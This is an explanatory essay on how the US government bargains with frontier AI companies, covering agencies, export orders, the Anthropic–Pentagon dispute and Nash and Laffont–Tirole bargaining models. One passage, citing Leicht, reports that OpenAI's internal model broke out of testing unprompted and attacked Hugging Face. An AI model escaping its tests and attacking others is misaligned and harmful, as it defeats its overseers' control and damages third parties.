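# Government negotiation with frontier AI companies: whether governing transformative AI would require statecraft

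## What does it mean to govern AI companies by negotiation?

Governments mostly regulate business through general rules, which are legal requirements that apply to every company meeting a stated description. Food-safety law, for example, requires every restaurant to keep its refrigerators below the same temperature, and an inspector can check this without knowing anything about the owner. But governments also make company-specific deals, which are terms settled with one named company, whether or not they are legally binding. For example, a town that wants a carmaker to build a plant there may negotiate how much tax relief the company will get and how many people it will hire in return. The next town may well agree to different terms.

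The companies that build the most advanced AI now face some of each. Most of them are in the United States, where Congress has passed no law on how they develop their systems and federal officials have relied heavily on agreements. This has led to the suggestion that governing these companies may come to resemble statecraft. A government would deal with an AI company somewhat as it deals with another powerful state, by getting to know it, using leverage, negotiating and making agreements. The argument has no founding text. Its premises come from lawyers, economists, foreign-policy scholars and people in the industry, and some who hold one premise reject another.

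### The companies and the agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list of models that qualify keeps changing. Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026 in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, and newer models have since overtaken the leading ones. Under the British government's 2023 definition, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adopts, the threshold also changes over time because a model has to match or exceed "today's most advanced models".

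Legislators need a threshold they can measure, so they have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Neither threshold will be limited to frontier models for long. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025 and that 239 will have passed the American one by 2030.

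A frontier company is one that develops frontier AI. People in the field also call these companies "labs", and Newsday gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs" when it reported on an executive order in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are the strongest publicly available models in December 2026. A looser count of frontier companies would add Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok), the French company Mistral, the Chinese company DeepSeek and perhaps a few more, but the total would hardly exceed a dozen.

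Few companies build frontier models because doing so takes enormous amounts of computing power and research talent. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out military research and counts private spending on every kind of AI, but a gap of about thirty to one leaves plenty of room for error.

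The legal research institute LawAI defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition concerns effects on the world, no laboratory test could settle whether a model meets it. Unlike frontier AI, which always exists because some models are always the best available, transformative AI may not arrive. LawAI's argument assumes only a real possibility that it will arrive within ten years, and much of the case for statecraft depends on how seriously one takes that possibility.

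On the American government's side, five bodies recur:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It also serves as the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent institute.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive technology.
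- The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, buys AI for military use.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, runs the classified tests that decide which models are capable enough for early government review.
- The White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates AI policy under the chairmanship of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in October 2026 and has a 120-day window for its work, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported.

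The administration recently renamed CAISI, replacing "AI" with the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", though the office's main agreements predate the change. The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

None of these bodies is clearly in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the officials who know most about testing models often lack the power to act on what they find, while those with the power lack the capacity to test. So a company that negotiates with "the government" may be negotiating with several offices with different goals.

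### What would make it statecraft

Governments routinely make individual deals with companies, as the carmaker's plant shows. One such deal isn't enough to support the comparison with relations between states, but four features would support it: the government maintains knowledge of each company, both sides have leverage, terms differ between companies, and compliance depends as much on the continuing relationship as on courts.

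Foreign ministries keep staff who follow one country for years and know who makes its decisions. The equivalent here would be officials who know how each frontier company works, what its next model can do and what its executives want. The companies now hold most of this knowledge. Segal writes that the ability to build new models, and insight into their strengths and weaknesses, sit mainly inside the labs, which understand the technology better than regulators do. CAISI has started to gather some of this knowledge for the government. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The government learns about particular models this way, but model testing reveals little about the companies' finances, internal disputes or plans.

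Leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses. A restaurant has almost none against a food inspector. A frontier company has more, because the government wants to use its models and needs its engineers to explain them. During the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, for instance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the military was still using Claude in operations in Iran. The government can award or withhold contracts, restrict exports and threaten legislation. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models relied on the gentler of these measures and ruled out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says federal leverage under the order rests on "incentives and partnership rather than compulsion".

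A government that negotiates with AI companies may also sign with some and not others, much as states make different treaties with different neighbours. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the government's earlier testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not cover all frontier companies. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect new directives from the secretary of commerce. Making such changes to a statute would have required an amendment, whereas the agreements needed only new talks. This is convenient for officials but perhaps makes it harder for outsiders to know the current terms.

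The remaining feature is how commitments are enforced. Much of what passes between Washington and the AI companies is not a contract that a court could enforce. In Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen describes "off the books" soft regulation, in which the major companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. Everyone involved expects that if those officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and stricter formal rules would probably follow. The companies therefore have a reason to show relatively safe products, even though no statute sets the standard. This is one columnist's account of an informal practice, and such practices leave few documents to check it against. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is close to how states keep informal understandings, where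 each side complies because it will need the other again.

The analogy is limited because a company is subject to its home country's law and a foreign state is not. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an order no government could simply give a foreign power. An American frontier company bargains with Washington knowing that Washington can stop bargaining and compel it, though doing so would have legal and political consequences. The argument depends more on how serious those consequences are, and whether they are growing, than on how closely companies resemble states.

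### From general rule to state ownership

Governments have more than two options. One can arrange them on a scale, according to how far the government's hold on a company depends on which company it is:

1. General rule: California, New York and Illinois have each enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for developers of frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.
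2. Supervision under a rule: *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes a law requiring developers to keep risks at an acceptable level, with regulators closely overseeing how each one complies.
3. Joint commitment: six companies have told the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.
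4. Company-specific deal: CAISI's agreement with xAI lets the government evaluate the company's models before the public can use them.
5. State ownership: a government takes over a frontier company outright because it judges the company too important to leave in private hands, a possibility that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* examines.

Bargaining peaks at the company-specific deal and largely stops further down the list, because an owner can give instructions. A government frustrated by negotiation can therefore move in either direction, towards a statute or towards control.

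Real arrangements mix the steps. The EU's AI Act is a general rule, but Sexton notes that European officials can also designate a model as systemically risky when it falls below the compute threshold, so the statute includes some case-by-case judgment. The June 2026 executive order resembles a general rule in that it defines a class of "covered frontier models" and lets the government examine them during a 30-day window before other trusted partners get access. But participation is voluntary, as in a deal, and a classified NSA process determines which models the definition covers. The six companies' pledge under the White House Accord of September 2026 sets the same deadlines for all of them but leaves each to adopt its own internal standards.

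The proposal to write general law about companies instead of models is hard to place on any such scale. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that training methods change too fast for regulation to be soundly based on the model, and that the corporate entity will stay relevant for longer. Under this approach, which it calls entity-based regulation, duties attach to the company as a whole. The duties could be identical for every frontier company, but a regulator would still have to know each company well to tell whether it was meeting them. A government can therefore know a company in detail without being committed to making deals with it.

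### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says AI governance is becoming a matter of negotiation might mean that this is happening, that it is good, or that transformative AI leaves no alternative. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept any one without the others.

It is fairly clear from the record that the United States government is bargaining with AI companies. It has the CAISI agreements, and in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This bargaining is more than a stopgap while Congress deliberates. When the administration presented its accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over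 regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

People disagree about whether such bargaining is desirable. In his Marginal Revolution column, Cowen defends it mainly on grounds of speed and competence. He argues that AI can change within weeks while Congress takes years, that a law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, and that national security officials understand the issues better than most legislators do. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see the same improvisation as a liability. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to ship software on time, where each workaround makes the next one harder until somebody has to rebuild the foundation. They want Congress to do the rebuilding and set up a new expert agency. Their complaint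 is mostly about stretching old laws to cover new technology, so it only partly applies to company-specific deals. A more direct objection is that bargaining allows favouritism. A critic of the June order told Fortune (2026) that leaving so much to the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. This objection is hard to answer by adjusting the details, because the same discretion makes the arrangement quick.

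The claim that transformative AI makes bargaining unavoidable is a prediction, and it is the least settled of the three. Cowen thinks the informal system has worked relatively well but cannot last, because somebody will eventually demand a formal answer about what the companies may do. By contrast, *The AI power paradox*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI "cannot be governed like any previous technology" and that global governance will be possible only if governments welcome technology companies to the table. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI business and would be among those welcomed, which is a reason to scrutinize the argument but not to dismiss it. LawAI assumes only that a technology with such large consequences for national security will inevitably bring some government oversight. This is easier to accept, but that oversight could come from a licensing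 statute instead of a negotiated agreement. Concluding that bargaining is also inevitable requires further premises about how fast the technology moves, who understands it and what the companies could refuse to do.

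## Why might transformative AI call for statecraft?

The argument for statecraft has six premises:

1. A few companies hold the capability.
2. These companies differ so much in aims, structure and safeguards that a single rule fits them badly.
3. The technology changes faster than governments make rules.
4. The companies know more about it than the state does.
5. The state and the companies each need something that only the other can give.
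6. One company's single decision could have consequences for a whole nation.

If all these premises are true, a government can't write a good rule in advance and can't do without the companies, so it would have to get to know each one and negotiate an agreement with it. But the premises vary in strength, and several support setting up a good regulator about as well as they support negotiating.

### A few companies, and how far they differ

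Computing power is the easiest part of the concentration to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data on chip owners put the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of five because they rent almost all the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The companies that own the machines are therefore not quite the same as those that build the best models, and a government that wanted to restrain a lab could put pressure on the companies it rents from. Epoch AI also finds that users other than the top labs have a lot of AI computing power, although the labs' share may become much larger within a few years. The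 premise holds today, but chips are only part of the reason, since a rich newcomer could probably rent the machines but would still lack the researchers.

The companies differ. Anthropic, for instance, has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission. In 2021, Ian Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* sorted technology companies by their attitude to governments. Globalist companies want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere, nationalist companies ultimately serve their home state, and techno-utopian companies have founders who hope to take over some of the state's work. Within four years, according to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the techno-utopians Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen had gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. Such shifts give officials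 good reason to keep their knowledge of each company current.

Differences in aims and structure among AI companies are a weaker reason for giving each company its own terms. Airlines differ in these ways too, and the same airworthiness rules apply to them all. A general rule can also allow for differences by requiring every developer to publish its own safety framework, as OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes for federal law. And when the government is the customer, differences between suppliers can make uniform terms more attractive. In the Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried points out that if each company sets its own limits on military use, an operation might comply with one company's policy and violate another's.

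Different terms do not always reflect differences between the companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions from its contract. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), the Pentagon then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions on ending a contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. If Wiblin is right, the difference in treatment had more to do with the quarrel than with the companies' safeguards. The claim that a single rule fits different companies badly is probably the weakest of the six.

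### Speed and knowledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. Legislators work more slowly, and rules they write early can target the wrong thing. Cowen gives the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which few outsiders worried about in 2024 but which were the main topic of concern by March 2026. Amodei has seen a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where fixed requirements that turn out to matter little can take up most of the compliance effort while large risks are left out. Revising a law is much harder for a legislature than revising its own policy is for a company.

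Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and doesn't conclude that governments should make deals. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block models that did badly. OpenAI also wants institutions with a legal basis that can update their standards as they learn. Fast change is a much weaker argument against a statute that creates an expert agency and lets it revise the tests than against one that lists technical requirements.

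Supporters of deals can answer that the agency needs a statute first, and that agencies are slow too. That is a fair point about the next few years, but deals also go out of date. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 and was trying to renegotiate them by early 2026.

The clearest testimony about the government's knowledge of AI comes from Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), they write that policymakers will have to make momentous choices about a technology government knows "worryingly little" about. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, but many of them have since left or lost their jobs. OpenAI also says that policymakers have limited visibility into recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

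The companies' own understanding is also limited. Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* recounts how OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of testing, without instruction, and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if OpenAI's executives had answered an official's questions honestly beforehand, the official might have had no warning. A law that requires tests and incident reports can also narrow the gap between what the companies and the government know, without any deal. The companies' knowledge advantage therefore supports close supervision more directly than negotiation.

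### The grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins base their proposal on the idea that the government and AI companies need each other. Private companies scaled up American AI with little government money or direction, but they think this approach is reaching its limits. The companies now need more electricity than they can get without government help. The essay cites an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The companies also need visas for foreign researchers, since a Georgetown University study found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. And they need protection from foreign spies, who could avoid the cost of training a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that encode it.

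In return, the companies would help military and intelligence agencies use frontier models and would make sure that officials understood their work. As a warning, the essay notes that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany had mastered its use by the next war. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation and rebalancing" as the technology changes, new companies appear and old ones fall behind.

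What the government offers in this bargain is hard to replace, since nobody else can issue visas or share classified intelligence. The government can more easily find a substitute for any one company. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* recounts that on the day in February 2026 when the administration cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for classified use. The government needs the industry more than it needs any one company, which affects who gets the better terms.

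Much of what the companies want also requires no separate negotiation. Faster permitting, for example, would help everyone who builds a data centre. Buchanan and Collins's model is the American railroads of the 1800s, where private companies did most of the planning and construction while the government organized permits and set general rules for track gauges, air brakes and the coupling of cars. Most of the grand bargain is therefore closer to industrial policy for a whole sector than to a treaty with each company. The security parts are different, because the government can hardly warn a lab about an attempt to steal its weights, or integrate its model into an intelligence agency, without dealing with that company individually.

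### When one company decides

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today stresses that Anthropic chose them with no government mandate or international oversight. In Bremmer's best-known case, Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online through its Starlink satellite network after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone strike on Russian naval assets, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

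Bremmer claims that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, which they built and whose rules they write, much as states have authority over territory. Bremmer's evidence in 2021 was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government told the companies to do this. In the original essay, which The Week quotes, Bremmer adds that the companies "maintain foreign relations" and answer to constituencies such as shareholders and users. Segal applies the idea to AI, arguing that a company in a dispute over taxes or regulation could cut a weaker state off from its models.

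Bremmer considers this new, because even the East India Company operated in physical space and through governments. Amodei cites the company as having taken on features of a state, which makes today's firms look less unusual. Either way, these decisions mattered because nobody else could supply the same thing at the time. Ukraine had no other satellite network, but a frontier lab's lead over its competitors may last only months.

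### The objection that companies are not states

Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations, thinks states will probably prevail over big technology companies. In a column excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that companies owe their legal personhood and limited liability to governments, and that Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force. Bremmer concedes most of this. He writes that corporations are creations of the state and that their servers, money and staff are in territory that some state controls.

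So "sovereignty" is too strong a word, but states do depend on the companies and would suffer for coercing them. Stephen Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, describes the companies as having "infrastructural power" over the inputs to AI, and interprets export controls and bans on foreign platforms as attempts by states to reassert themselves. CSIS's *Can Chipmunks Defeat Tigers?* argues that the states' weakness is political, because Western states still have most of the tools of violence but have lost the will to use them.

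Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, expects the government to regain the will to control AI companies. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and concludes that a company which holds such a technology, and sets conditions on the military's use of it, is building a rival centre of power. He argues that if the company doesn't accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. Wiblin replies that an action can be predictable without being acceptable. He adds that a government with this fear would have addressed the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers, but this one punished a single company over a contract. This is a good answer to Thompson's account of the Pentagon dispute, but it doesn't refute his prediction about much stronger systems,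 with which Wiblin partly agrees.

The events of June 2026 fit neither of Thompson's outcomes. The government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Within weeks the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the government see future models before release. A company that the government can legally compel can evidently still bargain with it, although from a weaker position than a foreign state.

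History suggests that the position may get weaker still. Jade Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), studies the state, firms and researchers in American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Leung calls these strategic general purpose technologies, meaning that they have great economic value and also affect national security. The thesis models how the three groups' goals, resources and constraints lead them to cooperate or conflict over the life of a technology. Leung used the model to predict that AI firms would face more pressure to serve national defence, researchers would lose influence, and the state would gain control through tools such as export controls. Leung also expected some firms to sell to the state with little friction. The Pentagon dispute, OpenAI's quick agreement and the June export order all fit these predictions. Leung also predicted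 that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms, which has happened in several American states but not yet in Congress.

Three technologies in one country are a small sample, and one of them, cryptography, is an awkward case. Leicht cites the "Crypto Wars", the US government's long fight to restrict encryption, as perhaps the most obvious example of a modern state failing to control a technology. But Leicht expects AI to be easier to control because it depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. If Leung and Leicht are right, bargaining may be a stage on the way to state control.

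### Regulation by unspoken threat

In his March 2026 Marginal Revolution column, Cowen describes "off the books" regulation, in which a state gets its way without giving orders because companies expect a stricter law if they alarm officials. Officials who learn of a new model do not officially approve it, and the company releases it anyway, but the officials keep the right to object later. Cowen calls this "creative ambiguity". The threatened law would bind every company, so one reckless firm could bring restrictions on careful firms too.

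The legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) developed a theory of such arrangements in *Agency Threats*. He argues that agency threats can work better than rules when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, for example just after an invention, but are much harder to justify once the industry has settled. AI meets the first condition about as well as any industry could. Jerry Brito (2014) counters that agencies often use informal methods to avoid the reviews that hold them accountable. Cowen defends the system on the grounds that it operates within rules that Congress and the agencies have already made. That is true, but it doesn't help an outsider find out what officials asked for.

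Cowen thinks the system has worked well because the United States has stayed ahead of China without a major catastrophe and the burden on companies has been manageable. The absence of catastrophe is weak evidence, since earlier models may not have been capable of causing one. He expects the ambiguity to end, after which a more legalistic process will take over and Congress will probably start paying attention. Cowen saw this beginning in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which turned quiet cooperation into a public fight. He would have preferred that the parties settle it privately.

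About half of this has happened. Anthropic took its dispute to court, where judges have issued conflicting rulings, and the June executive order put part of the informal system in writing. Congress has still passed nothing. The threat has also changed. In Cowen's account, the companies feared a future statute, but after the June export order they had reason to fear a directive that takes effect overnight. Leicht observes that developers "never call the bluff" and now do what the administration asks though no law requires it, partly from fear and partly because their own models worry them.

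### Is the cause AI or Congress?

Governments may bargain with AI companies less because of the nature of AI than because Congress fails to legislate. Before the current generation of models existed, Adam Thierer (2022) wrote that Congress had failed to keep up with technology, that the agencies it delegated to were overwhelmed, and that "soft law", meaning informal and collaborative arrangements, had become the normal way to govern new technologies. He found this especially true of information businesses such as social media, where the First Amendment also limits formal regulation. On this view, frontier AI is the latest technology that Congress has failed to keep up with, and a working Congress could remove much of the need for bargaining.

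Cowen could accept nearly all of that, since he says Congress "isn't up to the job". Thierer thought the situation unlikely to change, and for an official who has to act this year, a lasting failure is as real a constraint as a fact about the technology. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because Thierer blames the speed of technological change for part of the failure. But the diagnosis still matters, because if Congress is the problem, reformers should work on a statute before they build up a corps of officials to negotiate with labs. Even a minimal law would limit the bargaining, though not end it, and Leicht wants one soon because he thinks some sign of action from Congress would make officials more wary of overreaching.

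### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A government can negotiate with seven companies, but not with everyone who has downloaded the weights. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wanted to make companies parties to international agreements, but also expected AI to spread gradually to many small players and warned that a single defection could let a dangerous model escape.

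Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on its index of general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cyber capabilities was longer, at six to seven months.

These figures suggest that if Washington persuades a company to hold back a dangerous cyber capability, something comparable will probably be available to download in about half a year. That may be long enough to repair the most important software, but the deal would only delay the capability's spread. The terms of a deal also don't carry over to open models. Leicht recounts that the administration accepted the release of Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its classifiers, which are filters that make the model refuse dangerous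 requests. But anyone who holds a model's weights can train such filters out.

The argument for statecraft survives this in a narrower form. New dangers still tend to appear first in the most advanced models, which few companies can build. Publishing weights also adds users much faster than developers, because someone has to train an open model before others can download it. As Leicht notes, the leading open-weight models are also the leading Chinese ones, so restraining their developers would mean dealing with Beijing, which is ordinary statecraft. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, because somebody has to keep paying for models that others can use freely. If the money runs out, advanced development will stay concentrated in a few companies. If it doesn't and open models' lag shrinks to weeks,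 agreements with a handful of American companies will govern very little.

### Which premises need AI to be transformative?

Most of the argument rests on present conditions rather than forecasts. As of December 2026, a few companies lead, the technology changes faster than legislation, and the state knows less than the labs. The companies also differ from one another, but more powerful AI wouldn't by itself make a single rule suit them any less.

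The premises about mutual need and national consequences are the ones that become stronger as AI advances. At present the Pentagon can drop one supplier and sign with another. Amodei expects powerful AI to become the dominant source of a nation's military and economic strength, and suggests that a country even three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government that believed this could not do without its leading company for long. It also could not treat that company's decision to release a model, withhold it or move its training abroad as a private matter.

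The same forecast also gives the government more reason to stop bargaining. Amodei concedes that the most powerful systems may become like weaponizable nuclear material and need more aggressive regulation than he now proposes. Thompson expects the state to insist on control. Negotiating with each company separately therefore makes most sense when AI is too important for a government to ignore any leading developer, but the government has not yet decided that no private company should hold it.

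## What decides who gets the better terms?

When a government bargains with an AI company, the terms depend largely on what each side could do without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A lab whose models sell well to banks and drug companies can turn down the Pentagon, and the Pentagon can do without that lab if it has other suppliers.

### Splitting what a deal adds

The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two parties who would both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how to divide the gain. Nash assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also set conditions for a reasonable settlement. The parties should not accept an outcome if another would be better for both, parties in identical positions should do equally well, and removing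 deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the settlement. Nash proved that the only outcome meeting these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

If the parties can divide a fixed total however they like, as they can with money, that product is largest when both gain equally. Let V be the total value of an agreement, c the company's outside option and g the government's. Then:

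Company's share = c + ½(V − c − g)

Government's share = g + ½(V − c − g)

If both sides bargain equally well, each gets its outside option (what it would have without an agreement) plus half of what the agreement adds. If one side bargains better, economists give it more than half of that added value.

Suppose a contract to supply a model is worth 100 to the company and the government together. Without it, the company could earn 40 from other customers, and the government could get 20 from an older model. Agreement therefore adds 40, and if they split that gain evenly, the company ends up with 60 and the government with 40. If the government credibly threatens to scare off the company's other customers, which would cut the company's outside option to 10, the split shifts to 45 for the company and 55 for the government, without the threat being carried out. If a rival then offers the government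 a decent model, raising the government's outside option to 40, the company gets 35 and the government 65.

| | Company's outside option | Government's outside option | What agreement adds | Company gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| After the threat | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| After the rival's offer too | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |

The company's share can also be written as ½V + ½(c − g), so for a given V only the gap between the two outside options matters. A second supplier that improves the government's option by 10 lowers the company's share by as much as a threat that worsens the company's option by 10. But if the talks fail, the supplier is still useful, whereas carrying out the threat mostly leaves the government with a damaged company. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which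 threats matter.

### When an outside option changes nothing

These figures assume that talks can break down for reasons neither side controls. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the result changes if a party gets its outside option only by choosing to walk away. Nobody would walk away to take something worse than the deal on offer, so a threat to do so is empty. Two equally patient parties would then split the 100 evenly in all three cases, because every outside option in the table is below 50. The rival supplier would help the government only if the rival's model were worth more than 50, and the government would then get whatever that model was worth.

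*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other, and the prediction that unattractive outside options are irrelevant performed well. It is probably the better guide to a routine contract that both sides expect to sign, where a mediocre second supplier gives officials less leverage than they might think. Nash's prediction fits better when an election, a leak or a cyberattack could end the talks at any moment, as is the case for much of 2026.

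Muthoo shows that the side in less of a hurry gets more, and that how long each side can wait depends partly on what it receives while they disagree. The military went on using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic, which made delay easier for the Pentagon. The labs may be in more of a hurry. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that the labs have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that they can keep raising money.

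A negotiator can also gain by making it hard for themselves to back down, for instance by taking a public position that their supporters would punish them for abandoning. A lab that has told its staff it will never allow a certain use of its models can't easily concede, and neither can a defence secretary who has publicly demanded unrestricted use. Muthoo warns that when both sides do this, they may end in stalemate even though a deal would benefit both. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons looks a lot like this, though outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a real disagreement of principle.

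### What knowledge is worth

Unlike Nash's bargainers, officials who deal with a lab do not know everything relevant about the other side. A second invented example shows the resulting loss. Certain safeguards are worth 60 to the public and cost the company either 10 or 30, with equal odds, but only the company knows which. The government makes one final offer of concessions, such as faster permits, in return for them.

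A government that can't tell a low-cost company from a high-cost one has to concede 30 to be sure of a deal, for a net gain of 30. If it offered 10, a high-cost company would refuse, and the average gain would be only 25. A government that knows the cost can offer 10 to a low-cost company and 30 to a high-cost one, for an average gain of 40. The knowledge is therefore worth 10 per deal, and the government should spend no more than that on engineers and inspectors to acquire it.

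The uninformed government overpays a low-cost company by 20. Economists call this an information rent, a profit that a company earns only because it knows something the other side doesn't. Ignorance can also prevent deals. If the safeguards were worth 40 instead of 60, the government's best offer would be 10, and the public would get no safeguards half the time, even though a deal at 30 would still be worth making.

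Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out how a regulator should handle this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written when Jean Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, sets out the model. The regulator sees what a firm spends, but not how efficient it is to begin with or how hard it tries to save money. The best solution is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. The firm announces the cost it expects and later receives:

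Payment = A + b × (actual cost − announced cost)

Here A is a fixed sum and b is the share of any overrun that the regulator covers, and both depend on the cost the firm announced. The most efficient firm chooses a contract with b = 0, under which it keeps everything it saves. Less efficient firms choose contracts that cover part of their overruns. Every firm except the least efficient earns some information rent. The regulator could eliminate the rents by covering all costs, but then no firm would have a reason to economize.

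The model applies only partly to AI, because much of the burden a safeguard puts on a lab is a delayed release or a less useful AI system, and neither appears in the lab's accounts. Two of its lessons still apply. A regulator that can compare similar firms is less uncertain about their costs and can pay them less. Similarly, a government in touch with several labs can check one lab's claim that a safeguard is too expensive against what the others spend. The second lesson is that when buyers can't judge quality in advance, a fixed price encourages the firm to skimp on it. Safeguards are hard to judge before somebody attacks them, so a government that cares about them may do better to reimburse a lab's costs and accept some waste.

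### When investment becomes a hostage

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how terms between multinational companies and host governments change over time, a process he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company digs a mine, it can choose another country, so the host has to offer generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, and the host can raise taxes or even seize the mine. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the theory and the attempts to test it.

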